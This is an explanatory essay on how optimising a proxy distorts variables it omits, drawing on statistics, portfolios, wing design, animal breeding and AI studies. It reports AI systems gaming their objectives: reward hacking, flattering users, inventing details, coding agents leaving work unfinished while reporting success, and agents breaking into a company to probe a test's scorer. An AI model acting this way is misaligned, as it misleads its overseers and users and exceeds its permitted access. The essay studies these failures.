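When an optimiser selects among states that would have occurred anyway, the average shift in an omitted variable can be calculated from a simple statistical model. If the proxy score and the omitted variable are jointly normal with correlation *ρ*, and both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, then the omitted variable averages *ρz* among states with a proxy score of *z*. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, choosing states with a proxy score of 4 shifts the omitted variable's average by 2 standard deviations.

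If the omitted variables are independent of one another, they can't all correlate strongly with the proxy. The square of each correlation is the share of the proxy's variation that the variable accounts for, and these shares can't add up to more than 1. If *n* variables are equally correlated with the proxy, each correlation is at most 1/√*n*. With 100 variables that limit is 0.1, so a proxy score 4 standard deviations above the mean shifts each variable by at most 0.4 standard deviations on average.

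The result is very different if a single factor drives the proxy and all the omitted variables. The level of economic activity in a city, for instance, affects its traffic, noise, pollution and rents. Suppose such a factor has a correlation of 0.7 with the proxy and 0.7 with each omitted variable, and nothing else links them. Each omitted variable then has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with the proxy, so a proxy score of 4 shifts each one by about 2, however many there are.

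| How 100 omitted variables relate to the proxy | Average shift at a proxy score of 4 | Expected number more than 2 above average |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 2 |
| Independent variables that share the link equally | 0.4 | 5 |
| One common factor | 2.0 | 48 |

Small shifts can still add up. If each of the 100 independent variables is a small cost to the same household, their total rises by 40. The total has a standard deviation of only 10, so this is a rise of 4 standard deviations, the same as the proxy's. If half of the shifts help the household and half hurt it, they mostly cancel out.

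The model also assumes that the correlations stay the same at high proxy scores, which the extremal variant of Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt. The model works best for moderate selection from an existing population, as when animal breeders select for one trait and others change with it.

### Selecting a state and designing one

Selection alone rarely produces very high scores. If scores are normally distributed and an optimiser draws *N* states at random and keeps the best, its expected score is at most √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above average. This limit is 3.7 for a thousand draws, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. An expected score 10 standard deviations above average would take at least 5 × 10²¹ draws. Even choosing the best of a billion states would shift a variable that has a correlation of 0.1 with the score by less than 0.65 standard deviations on average.

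An optimiser that designs a state can go much further. Suppose an engine has 100 settings, each with two positions, one of which always gives slightly more power than the other, and the objective is power alone. The best of a million random combinations has, on average, at most 76 settings in the high-power position. An engineer who tries the settings one at a time can get all 100 there in about 100 tests, which puts power 10 standard deviations above the average for random combinations.

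With 10,000 settings, the difference is even greater. The best of a million random combinations has at most 53% of its settings in the high-power position, while the engineer can still put all 10,000 in that position. As the number of variables grows, random selection moves each one less, but deliberate design can still push every one to its limit.

High dimension doesn't by itself push almost every variable to an extreme. With *n* variables and *m* coupling constraints, an optimum at a corner of the feasible region has at least *n* − *m* variables at a limit, which is most of them when there are few coupling constraints. If the feasible region is a ball, the variables omitted from the objective go to the middle of their range, however many there are.

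### Portfolios that magnify errors

More free variables also give an optimiser more ways to exploit errors and gaps in its model. Investors have long had this problem with a method the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. The method finds the portfolio with the lowest risk for a given expected return, where risk means the variance of the return. The variables are the fractions of the investor's money in each asset. A fraction can be negative, which means the investor borrows the asset and sells it. Nobody knows the true expected returns, variances and correlations, so investors usually estimate them from past returns.

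DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an example with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 20%. The correlation between them is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's expected return as 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the money into the first asset and −535% into the second. The estimated return of this portfolio is 14.4%. Its true expected return is still 8%, because that is the true expected return of both assets, but its standard deviation is 26% instead of 20%.

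Michaud's *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989) argues that the main problem with Markowitz optimisation is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs. *Efficient Asset Management* (1998) uses the phrase "a molehill of garbage in, a mountain of garbage out" to describe how small input errors produce large output errors.

Adding assets creates more estimation errors for the optimiser to exploit. With 25 assets, an investor must estimate 350 numbers: 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. With 50 assets, the total is 1,325. The optimiser favours assets whose returns are overestimated or whose risks are underestimated, and the largest errors are usually bigger when there are more estimates.

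An optimiser can also choose combinations of assets that look safe only by chance. Suppose an investor has two months of data on two assets. The first returned 3% and then 1%, and the second returned 2% and then 6%. A portfolio with two-thirds in the first and one-third in the second would have returned 2.67% in both months, so its estimated risk is zero. An optimiser with 120 assets and 120 months of data can nearly always find a combination like this. *Fragility of Minimum-Variance Portfolios* (Ovalle, Laird and colleagues, 2026) explains that these spurious combinations can dominate the solution whenever the number of assets isn't small compared with the amount of data.

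DeMiguel and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by comparing optimised portfolios with the simplest alternative, putting an equal share of the money into each asset. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of their datasets. "With hindsight" means that the optimiser used the whole record, including the months on which it was judged.

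| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International share indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US shares grouped by company size and book value | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

In another dataset, of US industries, the optimiser's holdings in a single asset ranged from about −3,800,000% to 970,000% of the investor's money. DeMiguel and colleagues also tested more refined methods, many designed to cope with estimation error. None of the 14 methods they tested was consistently better than equal shares across the seven datasets. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison and found that equal shares were still hard to beat (*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*).

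Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues then calculated that the basic method would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. That is about 250 and 500 years, whereas investors typically use five or ten years of data.

Besides estimation error, the requirement grows because equal shares become a better strategy as the number of assets increases, since they spread the risk more widely. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* (Yuan and Zhou, 2024) proves that equal shares become optimal as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives the market and investors can diversify away the remaining risks. The optimiser therefore has to beat a better strategy with 50 assets than with 25.

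### Extreme holdings and small losses

Large errors in the holdings don't always cause large losses. Ovalle and colleagues give an example in which the investor wants only to minimise risk and can't hold negative amounts. The two assets have standard deviations of 0.99 and 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is entirely the first asset. If the first asset's standard deviation were 1, the best portfolio would be half of each, and if it were 1.02, entirely the second asset. In a simulation with 63 days of data for each estimate, the optimiser kept switching between the two. But even an investor who holds only the second asset has a standard deviation only 1% higher than necessary, because the two are close substitutes.

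Kritzman (2006) dismissed error maximisation as hype. One of his two examples used eight national share indexes with almost identical returns. In a comment on that paper, Michaud (2019) simulated an investor who estimated the inputs from 60 months of data. The optimised portfolios had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for an equally weighted portfolio and 0.37 for an optimiser with perfect information. Michaud runs a company that offers a rival method, so he has an interest in the result. Even on his figures, estimation error reduced the optimiser's Sharpe ratio by about a fifth, compared with about four-fifths for the US sectors in the table.

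Adding assets tends to increase the error, which both sides of this dispute can accept. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter that treats the extreme sensitivity of optimised portfolios as a fallacy, still notes that estimation error usually gets worse as investors add asset classes. One remedy is to reduce the number of free variables. *Post-Screening Portfolio Selection* (2026) proposes first identifying the few assets that matter, then estimating how much of each to hold.

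Adding far more variables can also help. *"Double Descent" in Portfolio Optimization* (Lu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) used ten years of monthly data (120 observations) to choose portfolios from sets of 2 to 700 assets, each a group of US shares. With fewer than 120 assets, the best annual Sharpe ratio on new data was about 0.8, with 39 assets. Performance got worse as more assets were added, but it improved again once the assets outnumbered the observations, and the ratio reached about 1.4 with more than 450 assets.

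When there are more assets than observations, many portfolios fit the past data equally well. Lu and colleagues' method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared holdings, which brings it closer to equal shares. They estimate that an investor who knew the true returns and risks could have had a Sharpe ratio of 1.42 with 121 assets, and at most 1.44 with any number. Most of the improvement beyond 121 assets must therefore have come from smaller errors rather than better investment opportunities. The extra assets helped because they increased the range of portfolios that fit the data equally well, and the method chose from that range in a way that avoided extreme holdings.

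### Wings with a bump for every test

Engineers have had similar trouble with aerofoils, the cross-sections of wings. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried to improve an aerofoil he had designed for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The optimiser minimised drag at one value of the lift coefficient, which measures how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. At first it made the aerofoil too thin to build, so Drela fixed the thickness at two places. He also had to fix the pitching moment, the tendency of the air to twist the wing, because the optimiser was changing it in a way that would have required a heavier structure.

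With these restrictions and 40 remaining free variables, the optimiser reduced drag by 13% at the lift coefficient Drela had specified. But as he gave it more variables, the range of lift over which drag fell narrowed until it had almost vanished. Outside that range, drag was higher than before. Drela concluded that the aerofoils became considerably worse in practice as the number of variables increased.

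The cause was a small bump that the optimiser had added to the surface. At low speeds, the air can separate from a wing and leave a bubble of slow air between itself and the surface, which adds drag. The bump filled this bubble. The bubble moves when the lift changes, so at other lift values the bump was in the wrong place and made the flow worse. The optimiser made two bumps when Drela included two lift values in the objective, and six when he included six. The losses between the tested values were much smaller with six bumps.

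Drela found a similar pattern with an aerofoil designed for speeds near the speed of sound. The optimiser reduced drag by 37% at Mach 0.74 (74% of the speed of sound), but drag increased considerably at lower speeds. In an earlier attempt, he had fixed the thickness at only one point, and the optimiser made much of the surrounding wing thinner.

Drela attributed the failures to the objective, which left out drag at every untested condition. His drag calculations weren't the problem, unlike the investors' estimates. With enough free variables, the optimiser could worsen drag at the untested conditions to reduce it slightly at the tested one. Other features had almost no effect on drag, and the optimiser left these slightly irregular instead of pushing them to a limit. Designers usually have to smooth the surfaces afterwards.

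Drela suggested that the number of test conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design variables. Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved a version of this in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. Suppose an optimiser with *m* free variables minimises a weighted sum of the drag at *r* test speeds, where *r* is no larger than *m*. For each speed, the gradient lists how much the drag changes with each variable. At the optimum, the weighted gradients add up to zero, so at most *r* − 1 of them are independent.

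Since *r* − 1 is less than *m*, some change of shape has no first-order effect on drag at any of the test speeds. Making that change by a small amount *t* alters drag at those speeds only in proportion to *t*². If the same change has a first-order effect at an untested speed, making it in the right direction reduces drag there in proportion to *t*. When *t* is 0.01, *t*² is 0.0001, so the improvement barely affects drag at the test speeds. The optimiser doesn't make it because the objective doesn't include drag at the untested speed.

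Designers therefore need at least *m* + 1 test speeds to avoid missing such improvements. The proof doesn't show that *m* + 1 is enough, or that an aerofoil optimised at fewer speeds will be worse than the original. *Comparison of Point Design and Range-Based Objectives for Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2018) describes testing at a single condition as the most common form of the optimisation problem and warns that it can lead to poor performance at other conditions.

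Li and colleagues also found a method that needs far fewer test speeds. At each step, it makes the smallest change of shape that reduces drag by about the same percentage at every test speed. They ran it with 3, 4 and 8 test speeds in a simplified simulation with 20 free variables, and the resulting shapes differed by less than 3%. As in the portfolios of Lu and colleagues, preferring small changes made the large number of variables much less of a problem.

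### Spheres in many dimensions

Researchers have also asked whether high dimension explains adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them, though they still look ordinary to people. An image classifier may have more than 100,000 input variables, since each pixel has several. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied the question with an artificial problem in their 2018 paper "Adversarial Spheres". The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the experiment.

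The data were points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. A neural network had to learn which sphere each point was on. Its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or squashed along its axes. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes ended inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so some points on the spheres must have been on the wrong side of the boundary.

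Random tests can miss such errors. Suppose that half of the ellipsoid's axes extend 0.91 from the centre, which is too short, and the other half extend 1.58, which is too long. In two dimensions, the elliptical boundary misclassifies about a third of the points on each circle, so a few tests would reveal the problem. In 500 dimensions, a random point lies partly along all 500 axes, and the errors of the short and long axes almost cancel out. The classifier then gets fewer than one random point in a trillion wrong, although every axis has the wrong length. An optimiser can still find an error just by moving a point along its sphere to the end of an axis. A low error rate on random states therefore gives little protection against a search, as with the single wrong rating at the railway junction.

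Later work suggests that dimension is only part of the explanation for real images. An altered image that fools one model often fools others in the same way, which would be odd if each model had its own random errors. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that models learn patterns that help to classify images but that people don't notice. They trained a model only on altered images, each labelled with the class that the alteration was meant to suggest, so a picture of a bird altered to make a model see a bicycle was labelled "bicycle". The model still did well on ordinary images.

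Training can also reduce the problem without reducing the number of pixels. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist small alterations, then searched for somewhat larger ones that would still fool them. These alterations also changed how people classified the images, while random alterations of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers had learned boundaries closer to those that people use, although *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautions that such training hasn't solved the problem.

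## What has been observed in AI systems?

To test Russell's claim directly, researchers would train a system on a known objective, pick a variable that the objective omits, and measure it before and after training. They would also need to know the variable's lowest and highest possible values. Few studies do all of this. Most record only a judge's overall quality score. A fall in that score is weaker evidence because it suggests that something people care about got worse, but doesn't show which variable moved, how close it came to a limit, or whether the objective omitted it or only gave it the wrong weight.

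### Quality that rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this kind come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the quality of a language model's answers changes as optimisation for a reward model's score gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of the labels. The smaller models' scores were the proxies, and the gold model's score counted as true utility.

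Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers to a prompt with the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation pressure by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000.

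With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-*n* sampling: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the original model, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the proxy. In the first curve, the gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and disappears at twice that distance. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, for instance, the gain peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5, and by *d* = 10 the answers are no better than the original model's. The second curve falls more slowly after its peak, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak's distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

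Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so quality fell less. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The experiment is good evidence of overoptimisation, but it doesn't identify an omitted variable. Gao and colleagues expected the decline to come mainly from answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. They also noted that their curves resembled those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose proxies omit some of the things people value, but they didn't test which explanation was right. The gold model is also just a stand-in for people. If it ignores something people care about, that variable could have changed a lot without affecting the curves.

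Later studies have found the same pattern with other kinds of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' second curve also fitted those results when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. In training on medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In training on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points from its peak. The gold scores came from questions unlike those in training, so part of the decline may reflect skills that didn't transfer.

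More training data delays the decline, but with quickly diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Each proxy then chose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score that each proxy reached grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would increase the gain by only 41%. The plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. Aouad and colleagues recorded only the proxy and gold scores, so their results don't show what changed in the answers either.

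True reward doesn't always rise and then fall when a proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of methods for selecting outputs, true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation pressure increases, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once.

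### Simulated roads, epidemics and patients

Simulators make it easier to see which variable has moved. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies for tasks in four simulators (traffic, an epidemic, diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained models of different sizes on each proxy and compared the proxy reward with a "true" reward they also defined. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as optimisation became stronger, and for four of these, the behaviour changed suddenly at some model size. The table describes one proxy from each simulator.

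| Task | What the proxy rewarded | What it left out | What larger models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | High average speed | Commute time | Stopped the car that was trying to merge |
| Epidemic | Public health and the economy | Political cost | Imposed restrictions earlier |
| Diabetes | Low health risk | Cost of treatment | Gave more insulin |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting | Game score | Survived longer and scored more points |

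The traffic case is the clearest example of a variable reaching a limit. The model controlled a car on a slip road, and the other cars behaved like human drivers. When the car merged, it slowed the much larger number of cars already on the highway. Smaller models merged anyway, with little disruption. Larger models kept the car still, which raised the average speed but put the car's own speed at its lower limit of zero. Its passengers never arrived, and the average commute became much longer.

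In the epidemic and diabetes cases, the omitted variables rose, but Pan and colleagues didn't report that they reached a limit. Whether the diabetes result is bad depends on whose preferences count. Larger models reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. By their figures, the larger models' treatment cost more overall. That is worse for a patient who wants the lowest expected cost, but perhaps not for one whose insurance pays.

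In these tests, omitting or replacing a variable led to a lower true reward more often than giving it the wrong weight. Four of the nine proxies contained the right variables with the wrong weights, and only one of them led to a lower true reward. The other five measured something different from the true reward, or measured it in only part of the road network, and four of them led to a lower true reward. But nine hand-picked examples don't show how common either problem is in practice.

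Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and the true reward usually had a strong positive correlation, even in the behaviour of trained models. The one exception was the merging task with average speed as its proxy. Someone who checked only the correlation might have thought most of the proxies were safe.

The BioBlue tests (Roland Pihlakas and colleagues, 2025) gave language models simple control tasks, such as harvesting a renewable resource without exhausting it or keeping several quantities near their targets. The models often did well for many steps, then drifted into increasing one quantity without limit while neglecting the others. This looks like the behaviour in Russell's claim, except that the stated objective included all the quantities. The tests suggest that a model can lose track of a complete objective during a long task, but they don't show whether this comes from the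 model's training, from copying its own earlier actions or from something else.

### Longer answers

Length is easy to measure in language models. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues mentioned that in other experiments they had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. A reward model processes the whole answer, so it can take length into account and may have learned that longer answers tend to be better. If so, the variable it omits is something like the reader's time.

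In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with about a billion. They trained each one separately against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. In one of the four combinations, average answer length grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

The shorter answer won in 55.6% of the pairs used to train the reward models, so the labels hadn't favoured long answers in general. Wang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for 14% to 30% of the increase in the gap between proxy and gold scores. This estimate comes from comparing training runs that happened to produce answers of different lengths, so it doesn't prove that length caused the gap. The answers also had no natural maximum length, so this is evidence that length shifted, but not that it reached a limit.

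Length explains only part of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The paper also reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### Invented facts and unanswered questions

Wang and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to testing Russell's claim directly. Neither of their reward models could check facts, so neither measured whether an answer was true. The researchers asked each language model about things that don't exist, 300 in all, including studies, laws, novels and towns. An honest answer would have been that the model couldn't verify them. They also asked 300 ordinary factual questions. Another language model classified the answers, and a manual check of 50 classifications found one borderline error.

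| Language model | Reward model used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left a factual question unanswered | Answered it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before this training) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | None (before this training) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
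| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Several of these figures are at or near a limit. With the Qwen reward model, the Llama language model invented details every time. With the Llama reward model, it left almost every factual question unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly with the Qwen reward model, from 41% to 35% and from 35% to 30%. The rate of invention also started at 83% or higher, so it had little room to rise.

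The two reward models omitted the same variable, but the rate of invented details rose with one and fell with the other. On answers written before training, the Qwen reward model scored invented details higher than honest uncertainty, by 0.46 standard deviations for one language model and 0.73 for the other. The Llama reward model did not score the Qwen language model's invented details higher, and among that language model's answers after training, it favoured those that deflected the question. To predict which way an omitted variable will move, a developer therefore needs to know which measured features depend on it or compete with it.

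By comparison, training barely changed sycophancy, which here means adopting a wrong answer that the user has suggested. Among answers that committed to one of the two options, the shift towards the user's suggestion stayed within 9 percentage points of its original size, although one combination produced too few such answers for a precise estimate. Both reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, with differences between −0.21 and 0.18 standard deviations, while the gold models scored them much lower. This fits the earlier argument that optimisation puts no pressure on a variable that doesn't affect the score.

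Little of this showed in the gold score, which rose, levelled off, and later fell by no more than 0.10 standard deviations. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Few questions in the main evaluation were about things that don't exist or included false premises. Anyone who recorded only the gold score would have seen a plateau, even though one model invented details every time it was asked about something that didn't exist.

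The choice of reward model very probably caused the differences in the table, because each language model started from the same state and trained on the same prompts in both conditions. The experiment doesn't show why the two reward models had learned different preferences. It also used only small language models, so larger ones might behave differently.

Wang and colleagues examined three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but only for simpler features. Headings, lists and similar formatting became 15 to 24 percentage points more common during preference training, then stayed at about the same level in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This is consistent with preference training encouraging formatting, but the stages also differed in other ways.

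### Missing answers and unreadable reasoning

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions and instructed it to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, but did not measure whether the answer was right or whether the model gave one at all.

The share of the 320 test questions with a proper answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. Accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%. All three measured features increased, with average length rising from 107 to 193 words.

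Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that responses may have been cut off before reaching the answer, which had to come last. The software stopped every response at 256 tokens, and by the end of training the average response was exactly that long. The reward for length kept increasing up to about 308 words, more than would fit within the limit. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help to distinguish the two explanations, but they hadn't done this.

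In either case, length reached a limit, and the answers were lost because they had to fit within the same fixed number of tokens as the text that earned the reward. This shared limit is a coupling constraint. An answer line would have added to the word total, so the reward did little to discourage writing one. But the reward did discourage stopping early, so the cut-off is a plausible explanation for much of the result.

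Sahoo and Shenk also prove that never answering is optimal for a reward of this kind, but answering can be optimal too. The proof assumes that the model can write equally long and jargon-filled text with or without an answer at the end, and both versions earn the same reward. As in the linear problems with tied solutions, the objective doesn't determine the omitted variable. The proof does show that a bare one-word answer scores worse than a long text with no answer.

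There is weak evidence that the model could still do the task. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. But the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 54.2% to 20%. The study also used only one model and one training run.

The overall score that Sahoo and Shenk tracked during training would have hidden most of the change. It gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, the average comes to 0.10 before training and about 0.03 afterwards. A lawyer using the system would certainly notice whether it was guessing or not answering, but both average close to zero.

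Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and their training objective may not measure how readable it is. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for marking where the reasoning began and ended, but not for clear writing. The reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in a later model, performance fell slightly. This suggests that mixing languages helped performance slightly, so training would have favoured it. But the reasoning remained partly readable, so readability declined without reaching an extreme. The mixing may also have come partly from the multilingual text that the model had learned from, and the result of adding the reward doesn't rule this out.

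### Systems in everyday use

Outsiders often don't know the exact objective of a deployed system, and companies tend to change several things at once. An audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues, published in 2025, avoided some of these problems by comparing two versions of each user's feed. Twitter's algorithm chose the tweets in one by predicting what the user would engage with, while the other showed recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

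The algorithm's selection contained more angry tweets and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological feed, although hostility was still far below its maximum. Users said the political tweets it chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer these tweets to the political ones in the chronological feed. Since the same people rated both feeds, differences between users can't explain these results. The audit doesn't show which part of the algorithm was responsible or whether stronger optimisation would have made the feed more hostile.

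In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in routine tests and early user trials, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

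This fits the idea that a variable moved because nobody was measuring it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, sycophancy hardly changed because the reward models didn't favour it, whereas users' ratings might well favour agreement. But OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects, so the new reward is only a likely cause. It also didn't report how much more often the model flattered people, so we can't tell how close the flattery came to a limit.

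Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, may have a related problem. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long tasks that were hard to check, the models often left out difficult parts and still reported success. In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that its operations could run without waiting for one another. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed, and the model reported that it had kept the old versions for compatibility.

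Here the measured variable would be how finished the work looks, and the omitted one would be how much of it is finished. Redwood Research suspects that training rewarded apparent success on tasks that graders couldn't easily check. That explanation fits the observation that the agents usually admitted the work was incomplete when the researcher asked directly, although they hadn't mentioned it in their reports. The researcher also found that having a second AI system review the work helped, but that the reviewer sometimes believed misleading descriptions too.

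These are one person's impressions, drawn partly from other users' reports, and the tasks were unusually long and difficult. The post gives no overall error rate. The researcher saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task, but wasn't sure how widely this applied. Some failures may have come from lack of ability, or from agents running short of room in their context window, which limits how much text they can process at once. The researcher didn't have access to Anthropic's training rewards, so the suggested cause is a guess. The researcher expected the problem to shrink quickly on tasks like these, with a 70% chance of a large reduction within a year, but to persist where even experts struggle to judge the work.

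AI systems can also target the scoring process. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked.

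## Do animal breeding and pay schemes show the same pattern?

Few AI studies have followed an omitted variable for long. Livestock breeders have decades of records, and some research farms have kept unselected animals alongside selected ones, which shows roughly what would have happened without selection. Breeders choose parents for a few traits, such as growth or milk yield, and for much of the twentieth century they left out most others. Similarly, employers who pay for measured output reward only part of their workers' effort.

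### How selecting for one trait moves another

Rauw and three colleagues reviewed over 100 studies of chickens, turkeys, pigs and dairy cattle. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, give the standard formula for how much trait 2 changes in one generation when breeders select only for trait 1:

change in trait 2 = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* × *σ*₂

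Here *i* is the intensity of selection, which is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents are in trait 1. The square of *h* is a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from genetic differences. The genetic correlation, *r*, is positive if the genes that raise one trait tend to raise the other, and negative if they tend to lower it. It arises because one gene can affect both traits, or because neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together. The standard deviation of trait 2 is *σ*₂.

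Take protein yield and fertility in dairy cows. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period, and a genetic correlation of −0.18 with protein yield. Suppose that protein yield has a heritability of 0.25 and that only the top tenth of animals become parents, so *i* is about 1.75. The change in fertility per generation is then

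1.75 × 0.5 × 0.2 × (−0.18) = −0.03 standard deviations

Protein yield rises by 1.75 × 0.25, or 0.44 standard deviations, each generation. If these numbers stayed the same for ten generations, the average cow would yield more protein than 99.999% of the original herd, and fertility would have fallen by 0.3 standard deviations. Most of the variation in fertility isn't genetic, though. Measured against the genetic variation alone, the fall would be 1.6 standard deviations, so the average cow's genes for fertility would be worse than those of about 94% of the original cows.

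The formula is a version of the earlier rule for correlated variables, but breeders select again in every generation, so small shifts accumulate. The formula is less reliable over long periods because estimates of genetic correlations are imprecise and differ between populations.

A farmer who looked only at the herd could easily miss the conflict. The correlation between two traits in living animals is

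*h*₁ × *h*₂ × *r* + *e*₁ × *e*₂ × *r*ₑ

where *e* is the square root of one minus the heritability, and *r*ₑ is the correlation due to the environment. In the example, the genetic part is only −0.018. If good feeding helps both traits a little, so that *r*ₑ is 0.1, the environmental part is 0.085 and the total is about +0.07. The best milkers would then be slightly more fertile than the others, although selecting for milk lowers fertility.

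### Faster growth, weaker legs

Broilers, chickens bred for meat, are the clearest case in the review by Rauw and colleagues. Their average growth rose from 21 grams a day in 1965 to 45 in 1996. Breeders selected them almost entirely for body weight at a certain age, and the generations were short. Breeders selected pigs less strongly and for more traits. The table gives some of the differences collected in the review.

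| Animals | Problem | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | Death by 42 days of age | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Broilers | Abnormal cartilage in the leg | 47.5% | 1.2% |
| Turkeys | Death in an outbreak of erysipelas, an infection | 11.8% | 1.6% |
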